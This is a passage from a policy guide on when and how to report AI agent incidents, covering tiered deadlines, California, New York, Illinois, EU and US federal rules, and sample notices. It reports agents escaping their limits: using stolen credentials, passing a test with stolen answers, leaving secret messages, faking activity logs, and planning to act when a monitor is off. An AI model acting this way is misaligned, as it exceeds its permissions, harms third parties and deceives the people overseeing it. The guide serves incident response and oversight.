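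Agents also need a short list of events that trigger immediate notification, even if they happen only once. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report a single case of smallpox. Their list consists of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer. A freight broker's list might include any attempt by an agent to use someone else's credentials or to switch off a monitor.

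Counting affected copies, users or places is the easiest test to apply. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 10% of users, or a disruption of more than 24 hours. They also require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria on ten real incidents and found that combining made a large difference. In one incident, users of the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the case met the criteria only when the images were combined. The team chose the incidents and made the judgment calls itself, so the exercise tests the framework's logic rather than how other people would apply it.

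Arnold and Llerena propose the sixth test for reports to governments and the public. They would include information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveals failures of safety and security. This test comes closest to the purpose of notifying a government. It also adapts over time, since an event that is unexpected now may be routine a few months later.

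This test is hard to apply because an operator has to guess what the recipient already believes, and two honest engineers could guess differently. Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a criterion and rejected it, partly because their criteria for patterns and near-misses already cover the useful part. Ortega makes the test more concrete. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose national security risks, and any event that weakens a claim in it would be reportable. This gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, as Ortega concedes, and a government body might have to review each case before release. An operator could still use a modest version by listing what it has told its partners its agent will never do.

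It makes sense to use different tests for different recipients. The clinic should hear about any outside effect on its own deliveries, even if the fault is familiar to everyone else. For the developer and the government, it is usually better to notify them only if the event would change their assessment of the risk, with a short list of events that they are always told about.

### Deadlines in tiers

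A single deadline for every event would be too slow for the clinic and too demanding for a blocked login. Other industries vary their deadlines. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity, and aircraft operators must report an accident immediately. For AI, Ortega proposes that developers report every national security incident within 24 hours of discovering it, to balance the agency's need to act with the developer's need to understand what happened. Arnold and Llerena would allow longer deadlines for many events, even ones like the Hugging Face breach, and would let companies aggregate and anonymise some reports.

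A longer deadline may be reasonable for reports to government, but Hugging Face needed to know at once that OpenAI's agents held its credentials. A schedule should therefore set a separate deadline for each recipient.

Here is one that the broker might adopt, using the severity levels from the earlier scale. Statutory deadlines apply on top of it.

| Level | Affected party | Developer | Government agency |
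|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1: a near-miss, or a breach with no outside effect | No notice | Monthly summary | Quarterly summary |
| 2: an outside effect that someone can still put right | First notice within 24 hours | Weekly summary | Quarterly summary |
| 3: an effect that is permanent or soon will be | Telephone within an hour if anything can still be saved, otherwise within 24 hours | First notice within 24 hours | First notice within 24 hours if the model may be at fault |
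| 4: serious harm, or permanent effects in many places | Telephone within an hour | Telephone within an hour | Telephone within an hour |

The schedule needs three further rules. If harm is still going on, the operator treats the event as at least level 3. The operator rates events together if they have the same cause and fall within 30 days of one another. If the news would surprise the developer or the agency, the operator sends that recipient a first notice within 24 hours, whatever the level.

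Each row should prompt a different action from the recipient. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) extends the cost-loss rule to several warning levels by assigning each a particular protective action. The operator can merge two levels if a recipient would respond to both in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests also matching the required documentation to the severity of the event, and adds that companies bear the cost of reporting only when an event occurs.

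In the case of the forty cancellations, the reviewer reads the log for half an hour on 2 March and estimates a 60% chance of a real error. The clinic's loss will become permanent on 9 March, so the case is level 3. The broker calls the clinic and the carrier within the hour. Because the model may have caused the error, the developer and the government agency also get first notices by the next morning.

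An agent tries to log in with another carrier's password and fails. This is level 0 and would normally go into the monthly summary. But the agent also wrote that it would try again when the monitor was off. That would surprise any developer, so the broker sends a first notice within 24 hours. Under the schedule, that carrier gets no notice. This is debatable, since it might want to change a password that somebody has left in an old email.

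Over four weeks, the broker's agent accepts an optional $4 handling charge that nobody asked for, in 5,000 bookings for 300 customers. No single charge warrants the notice that a $20,000 loss would, and sending 5,000 separate notices would crowd out all other notices. Pooled, the charges are one level 2 event worth $20,000. The AI Incident Database classes such repeats as "variants", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines as incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. The broker can send all 300 customers one message with a refund, and give the developer one description with a count. The developer should take an interest even though the sum is small, because an agent that accepts a $4 charge unasked might also accept a waiver of liability.

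An operator could abuse pooling by splitting one fault into several to keep each below a threshold, or by lumping a serious event in with trivial ones. The operator should pool events only when it has evidence of a common cause, and should rate the pool's severity at least as high as that of its most serious event.

Some problems have no clear beginning or end, such as a steady trickle of wrongly addressed messages. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating these as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some losses and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. The broker could include the usual rate in its monthly summary and send a separate notice if the rate doubled. This works only once there is enough data to know the usual rate, and for most agent faults there isn't yet.

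### Early notice or complete notice

The main argument for notifying before the investigation ends is that the value of *L* shrinks. Another is that recipients often act well on very little information. A full account of the 11 September 2001 attacks took years, but the US aviation regulator, as Ortega notes, closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center.

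Others worry that early notices will distract the people fixing the problem, and mislead and overwhelm recipients. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, advised against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis and against treating reporting rules as a substitute for the ability to respond (slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The Forum's members have an interest in more time because they would have to write many of these reports, but their concerns may still be valid.

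Reporting an incident takes time away from responding to it. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a government panel, says that a single cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. If four agencies each require a different form on the first day, someone will have to fill in forms when they should be changing passwords.

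A common compromise is to send a short notice first and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena recommend this when rapid reporting would interfere with the response, with the full report due once the event is over or when officials ask for it. The short notice limits distraction, because one person who isn't working on the repair can write four sentences in twenty minutes and send the same notice to everybody.

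Waiting to notify does not guarantee accuracy, as OpenAI's mistaken statement to Services Australia about credentials showed, but a bare early notice can also be wrong. If the broker wrongly tells the clinic that a delivery has been lost, the clinic may order twice. Wrongly telling the carrier that its passwords are safe is worse, because the carrier then leaves them unchanged while someone else can use them. First notices should therefore avoid reassurance, and "we don't know yet" is better than "we have found no evidence".

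The compromise doesn't keep recipients from being swamped, and may make the problem worse by turning one document into two. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting duties burden the receiving authorities as well as the senders, especially if reports have to be reviewed by hand. Only thresholds, pooling and periodic summaries reduce the number of notices. If an operator follows the compromise but sends a first notice for every blocked request, its notices will still be easy to ignore.

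A notice can also leave out too much. It has to include the fact that makes it urgent, or the recipient may treat it as an ordinary vulnerability report, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's email. The sender should give a date for the full report, because a company may feel that a four-sentence notice has fulfilled its duty.

### Who may decide

An organisation should set the criteria and severity scores that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, and decide in advance who will apply them. For levels 2 and 3, the best choice is probably the person leading the response that day, who has the facts and is available. Lawyers and senior managers can comment on the draft, but only until the deadline. The head of the project that the agent was working on shouldn't make the decision, because that person has the most to lose from a notice.

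For level 4, many companies will want an executive to decide. They will also need a deputy who can make the decision if the executive can't be reached.

The default matters as much as who is named to decide. If the default is to wait, nothing goes out until someone approves it. Suppose four people must each approve a notice, and each has an 80% chance of doing so within a day. If they act independently, there is only a 41% chance that all four will approve it within the day. An approver who is ill, away for the weekend or mildly uneasy can hold up the notice without objecting. If the default is to notify, the notice goes out at the deadline unless a named person stops it and records why, so anyone who wants a delay has to justify it rather than just not reply.

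Notifying by default produces more false notices, particularly when everyone is too busy to check. That is worthwhile when a notice costs $20,000 and might avert a $2 million loss, but not for a public announcement that could reveal an unrepaired flaw to attackers or cause a run on dialysis supplies. The broker should therefore notify the clinic, the carrier and the developer by default, but wait by default before telling the press. If someone stops a private notice, that decision should expire after a few hours, and the notice should then go out unless the same person stops it again.

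## Meeting the legal deadlines in the United States and Europe

The broker's schedule is voluntary, but developers of the largest AI models face legal deadlines. California and the European Union already have such rules, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The rules mostly bind developers, so an operator like the broker will usually have no duty under them. They require reports to governments, but none requires a developer to tell the clinic that its delivery is gone. More general laws on data breaches and cyber incidents may add other duties.

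### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), defines these as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

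A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
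3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text as reprinted by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The reporting form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

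The duty covers only incidents that involve models above the computing threshold. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, so whether a company must report an agent's failure could depend on which of its models the agent ran on.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. On 2 March, the clinic's cancelled delivery isn't a critical safety incident under any of the first three categories, because nobody has yet come to harm. The 24-hour rule would apply once one patient had been injured and others were still in danger.

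The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, quotes the penalty clause, which names only large developers. A small company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but faces no penalty under this clause for failing to.

Few people would learn of an incident from the report, because the law exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act. The emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names.

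### Why three categories require harm

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's supporters accepted several changes to address opposition. These included limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", removing a requirement for independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SF Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that lawmakers also narrowed the hacking provision so that companies need to report hacking only when physical harm occurs. Anthropic supported the bill, while groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

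A harm test has advantages. An injury is easier to establish than a deception, and the test produces fewer reports, so a state office can read them all. But as Arnold and Llerena observe, if companies report only mass casualties and enormous damage, the government will learn little it didn't already know. The test works especially badly for stolen models, because the developer has nothing to report until the thief hurts someone.

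### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories as California's law, so the compromise reached in California will soon determine what developers must report in all three states. The New York and Illinois laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

New York's reporting period also starts earlier. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a company must report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose an engineer finds strong but incomplete evidence on a Friday evening that a model has been deceiving its monitors. New York's deadline would fall on Monday evening. In California, the company could argue that it hadn't yet "discovered" anything, and the 15 days might not begin until its investigation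 ended. New York's legislature had also wanted to require reports of incidents that a company believed to be imminent, but that provision was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

New York's fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois has its own recipient and penalties, which developers will need to check in the act before January.

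### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories don't apply. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested the breach against the fourth, which applies only if all its conditions are met.

The first condition is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could also say they had used every available means to finish a task. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR's investigation in late August found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their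 own activity logs.

The breach probably meets the condition about evaluations too. It happened during a test, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set exercises, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The law requires a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from that, though a group of agents that can break into a company without instruction is clearly more dangerous than one that can't. They also note that most improvements in AI capabilities raise such risks to some extent. If any improvement were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing, so a court would probably require more.

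California officials decided the breach wasn't reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the evidence of faked logs wasn't yet public. The office told Mission Local in September that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the breach separately.

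Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent's escape has so far clearly met the states' definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, if the emergency office receives no reports, it can't easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are ignoring the law.

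The four categories still apply for now, but California may tighten its rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

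### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. That wording does not set a number of days.

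The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta hasn't, so it has to show that it complies by some other adequate means. For signatories, the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the time allowed depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
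- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a power cut, probably because a disruption can still spread and the authorities can do more with an early report. If so, the deadlines follow the same principle as the cost-loss rule.

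The Code also requires much more follow-up than California does. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and what the company has done or recommends. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents. Only this last requirement affects the broker, because the developer should already have told it where to report the cancelled bookings.

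Article 73 of the act separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. In most cases the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. A freight-booking agent is probably not high-risk. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should check the current date for its type of system.

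### Whether the breach was a "serious incident" in Europe

The act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta report that the Hugging Face breach arguably led to none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

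OpenAI signed the Code, so it has agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whatever a court might decide about the definition in the act. It linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but the date isn't public. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, could argue that the same event wasn't reportable at all.

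A second dispute concerns the act's exemption for research activities. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. Arnold and Llerena say the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The exemption may therefore fit the unreleased model better, although the two models attacked Hugging Face together. If the exemption covers such tests, the reporting duty will not apply to the most capable models while their developers know least about them.

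### What the European Commission has opened

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic, although some news reports had suggested otherwise. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, described the AI Office as investigating the companies in October, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that it had opened an investigation. In the Commission's most recent statement, which Stanciuc (2026) quotes via Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that a formal investigation could open in December or slip to January.

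The AI Office had sent the requests by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent them because it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU.

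The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. But any case may be about something other than late reporting. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts doubt that the act covers such research.

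### Federal demands without a federal law

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has escaped its limits. Computer crime law doesn't fill this gap. Fischer and Presta point out that it requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to prove against anyone when an AI system acted by itself.

The White House has relied on agreements and public pressure instead. On 29 September 2026 it released an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

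Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force took a harder tone. They declared that notification was "not optional" and called it a "critical national security obligation". In the full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), they told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. They also told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

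This is the only US or European demand that directly covers affected parties. It is also the hardest to enforce because the statement includes no penalty and cites no statute. It doesn't define an incident or specify how many hours "immediately" allows, so a company that wants to comply has to decide both for itself. A schedule like the broker's would at least let the company show that it had a reasonable rule and followed it.

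*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael's reporting process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting didn't cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

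Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, says that the task force changed course in mid-November and urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily. This is thin evidence for an important change, and a company shouldn't rely on it without official confirmation. The post also describes Michael's reporting protocols as still in development.

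The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and it had not become law by the end of November. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new official at the Department of Commerce. Three of the four triggers for reporting don't require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment has arguably escaped its developer's control. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute that.

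The bill would also override the state laws on incident reporting. Developers would file one federal report instead of three state ones, but if a court later struck down the federal duty, the ban on state rules might remain. SB 53 offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or even guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that opts in then breaks California law if it fails to follow the federal document. If Michael's process is strict enough, California could make it enforceable this way without action by Congress.

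### Proposals for a broader duty

Most proposals start by removing the requirement that an incident cause harm. Arnold and Llerena would at least make model theft and loss of control reportable in every case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes adding near-misses. It also proposes covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, when nearly all known cases of 2026 happened.

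Under the regime that Ortega proposes for national security incidents, the government agency that received a notice could coordinate an emergency response, examine the AI system to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on how American regulators handle nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. They would address a serious problem with the state laws, under which the receiving office gets a few sentences about an incident and can do little with them.

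But Ortega's 2025 paper deals with models that companies have released to the public. As written, the regime would probably have missed at least the unreleased model's part in the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write a national security case for internal use as well, and after 2026 there is a strong argument for requiring them to.

These proposals all concentrate on developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that thresholds based on computing power suit agents poorly, and that legal requirements should depend on how autonomous a system is, where it operates and what tools it can use. They would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, because a developer that releases a model for download can't see what other people's copies do. This is the only approach here that would clearly cover the broker. It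 would also cover very many small businesses, many without anyone who knows what a critical safety incident is, so it would need a simple reporting form and a threshold well above a blocked login.

A wider trigger would have made some reports due earlier in 2026. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August. Services Australia got its email on 10 September. But those reports would have gone to American state offices, and the Australian agency might still have heard nothing. Arnold and Llerena would empower governments to pass warnings on to vulnerable companies, which would help. A simpler rule would require the developer or operator to tell the affected party directly, by a separate deadline.

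GovAI recommends more reliable "agent attribution," which would help when nobody sends a notice. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If agents carried a reliable sign of who ran them, a victim could contact the operator directly.

### Working with several deadlines at once

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, a developer discovers that it has lost control of an agent, that the agent has shut down a European hospital's systems, and that a patient has died. If other patients are in danger, California's 24-hour report is due by Tuesday morning. If the Code's two-day limit for critical infrastructure covers the hospital, that report is due by Wednesday. Reports to New York and Illinois are due by Thursday morning, and California's ordinary report is due by 19 January.

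The developer should manage these as a single project and send every government recipient the same first notice on Monday. It should telephone the hospital before sending the notice, although no law in the table sets a deadline for that call.

| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident (four categories) | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
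| California SB 53, urgent cases; in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| New York RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same four categories | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million |
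| Illinois SB 315; from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same four categories | See the act | 72 hours | See the act | See the act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55; in force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | No fixed point | Without undue delay | AI Office | 3% of yearly sales |
| EU Code of Practice; in use, voluntary | Signatories | Serious incident, by type of harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days: infrastructure; 5: cyber breach; 10: death; 15: other serious harm | AI Office | None of its own; Article 55 applies |
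| EU AI Act, Article 73; originally from 2 August 2026, postponement proposed | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | Set by member states |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026; no statute cited | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Not defined | "Immediately" | Federal government, affected parties and the public | None named |

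## Writing the notice and reaching the right people

Under its own schedule, the broker has an hour on 2 March to telephone the carrier and the clinic, and until the next morning to notify the developer and the government. If only one person is free to make the calls, they should first call whoever can prevent the most harm.

### Whom to tell first

In this case, the first notice goes to the carrier, which can restore all forty bookings at once and has a telephone number for the clinic, which the broker may not have. The clinic is second because the carrier's lorry may already be full, and the clinic would then need time to find supplies elsewhere. The customers behind the other 39 bookings follow in order of delivery date, earliest first.

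The developer is next, because it can look for the same fault at other operators. If the developer had noticed the problem first, it would call the broker, which can stop the agent and has the records. The government agency can warn other carriers but can't restore a booking, so it can wait a little longer. The public usually comes last, because most people can do nothing about a cancelled delivery and an early announcement might alert thieves to a password that still works.

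The order changes in some cases. If the agent is still running and the broker can't stop it, the developer should get the first call, since it may be able to cut off the model. If someone is in immediate danger, emergency services should get the first call. A public announcement should come earlier when there are too many affected parties to call, or when the operator can't reach them.

*S 6.65 Notification of parties affected by security incidents*, from a German government catalogue of IT safeguards, uses a similar order. It emphasizes notifying those who could suffer direct damage and those who must take countermeasures, and adds the general public "if necessary", especially if the news has already leaked.

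NIST, NSA and CISA also list affected parties before government and the public. But their guidance puts notifying all three groups in the last of its five stages, after recovery, so a company that followed the stages in order would repair its own systems before calling the clinic. The agencies probably don't intend this, since they want companies to apply the practices throughout an incident. The Frontier Model Forum more usefully distinguishes reporting, a one-way message to an authority after the event, from response, a real-time exchange that includes affected parties. By that definition, calling the clinic is part of the response and shouldn't wait for the compliance department.

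Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly justified, because the practices aren't written for a clinic, and a victim who doesn't know whose agent was involved won't know which company's reporting channel to use. But when NSA (2026) announced the guidance in October, it urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, which would at least include the broker.

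*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes an early proposal for who should receive what information. Governments would get the most, including details of models still in training. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, incidents, near-misses and safeguards. Affected parties aren't included, probably because the proposal is meant to inform policy and safety work rather than to handle emergencies.

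Under the same proposal, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it would be a bad rule for urgent warnings, because the same fault can hurt the customers of a developer that contributes nothing. Kolt and colleagues offer better criteria for choosing a government recipient, which should be an agency that can keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and stay independent.

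### What a first notice contains

| Field | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time, with the time zone | Find the event in its own logs |
| What the operator observed | Judge how serious the event is |
| Systems and accounts touched | Know where to look |
| Model and version | Check whether its own agents run on the same model |
| Whether the activity continues | Decide whether to cut off access |
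| What the operator has stopped | Avoid duplicating that work |
| What the operator doesn't know | Take precautions against it |
| What the recipient should do | Start before reading the rest |
| A contact who answers day and night | Ask questions at a weekend |
| Time of the next update | Notice if it doesn't come |

Time zones are easy to get wrong, so giving times in both local time and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) prevents confusion. For example, most of the United States put its clocks forward on 8 March 2026, so 9 a.m. in Chicago was 15:00 UTC on 2 March but 14:00 UTC on 9 March.

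*Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*, a set of conference slides, summarises a longer list from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. That list includes severity factors, documentation on the model and ethical impact. Those items belong in the follow-up report, because collecting them would delay the first notice.

Here is a complete first notice from the broker to the carrier, with invented names. The broker sends it straight after the phone call so the carrier has the details in writing.

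> **Our AI agent cancelled 40 of your bookings. Please restore them today,** starting with EH-77120, a delivery of dialysis supplies due on 9 March. Then please change the password for the account "dispatch2" and keep your logs from today. This is our first notice, reference MF-0302, sent on Monday 2 March 2026 at 10:10 Central (16:10 UTC). Between 09:00 and 09:04 Central (15:00 and 15:04 UTC), an AI agent that we run logged in to your booking system as "dispatch2" and cancelled the bookings. We had not told it to use your system. The agent runs on the model Corvid, version 4.1. We stopped it at 09:50, and the activity has ended. We don't know why it did this, what else it opened, or whether anyone else has the password. Dana Ortiz answers (312) 555-0142 day and night. To check that this notice is genuine, you can ring the number on the Marlow Freight website and quote the reference. We will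 update you by 18:00 Central today (00:00 UTC on 3 March), even if we have nothing new.

The heading mentions the agent and the cancellations so that the carrier doesn't mistake the notice for a routine vulnerability report, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's email.

Suppose the broker then finds a mistake.

> **Correction: a second copy of our agent stayed in your system until 11:20.**
>
> Follow-up 1 to MF-0302, sent Monday 2 March 2026, 11:35 Central (17:35 UTC)
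>
> We were wrong to tell you that the activity had ended at 09:50. A second copy of the agent was also using "dispatch2" until we stopped it at 11:20 Central (17:20 UTC).
>
> Please end every open session for "dispatch2". Changing the password may not have closed them.
>
> We know that the second copy opened 212 customer contact records and cancelled nothing.
>
> We estimate that both copies found the password in an old email.
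>
> We do not know whether either copy saved the contact records elsewhere.
>
> The contact is the same, and we will still update you by 18:00 Central.

The broker sends this without waiting for 18:00 because it changes what the carrier has to do. The message repeats the false statement so that anyone at the carrier who relied on it knows what to reconsider. An engineer had stopped one copy of the agent and wrote that the activity had ended. The engineer could have avoided the mistake by writing "we stopped the copy that cancelled the bookings", which was true.

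If the broker has already sent the first notice to the developer and the government agency, it should send them the correction too. The clinic doesn't need the correction, because it only has to know whether its delivery is coming.

### Saving the evidence before explaining it

While one person makes the calls, another should save the evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a tentative proposal on an online forum, would devote the first six hours to this. The response team would secure the logs, record which model versions were involved, restrict access to the evidence and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. It would also keep what it observed separate from what it thinks happened, so that the first plausible explanation doesn't become the official one.

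For the broker, this means turning off automatic deletion, then copying the session logs, the agent's instructions and the emails it read to storage that the agent can't alter. The engineer should also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and give the hashes to someone outside the team. For agents that worked together, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also logging the messages and intermediate results they passed to one another. Microsoft warns that default privacy settings reduce the records available to investigators, so some of these records may never have existed.

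The agent's log shows what the agent tried to do, but the carrier's server log is better evidence of what changed. The first notice therefore includes a request for the carrier to keep its logs.

Xiyue has officials consider warning other labs and the maintainers of affected software between 24 and 48 hours after the event, which is too slow for affected parties. Xiyue mainly addresses cases where a lab may have found a dangerous new capability and the facts take time to verify. The carrier's problem is simpler, and the broker can telephone the carrier while saving its logs.

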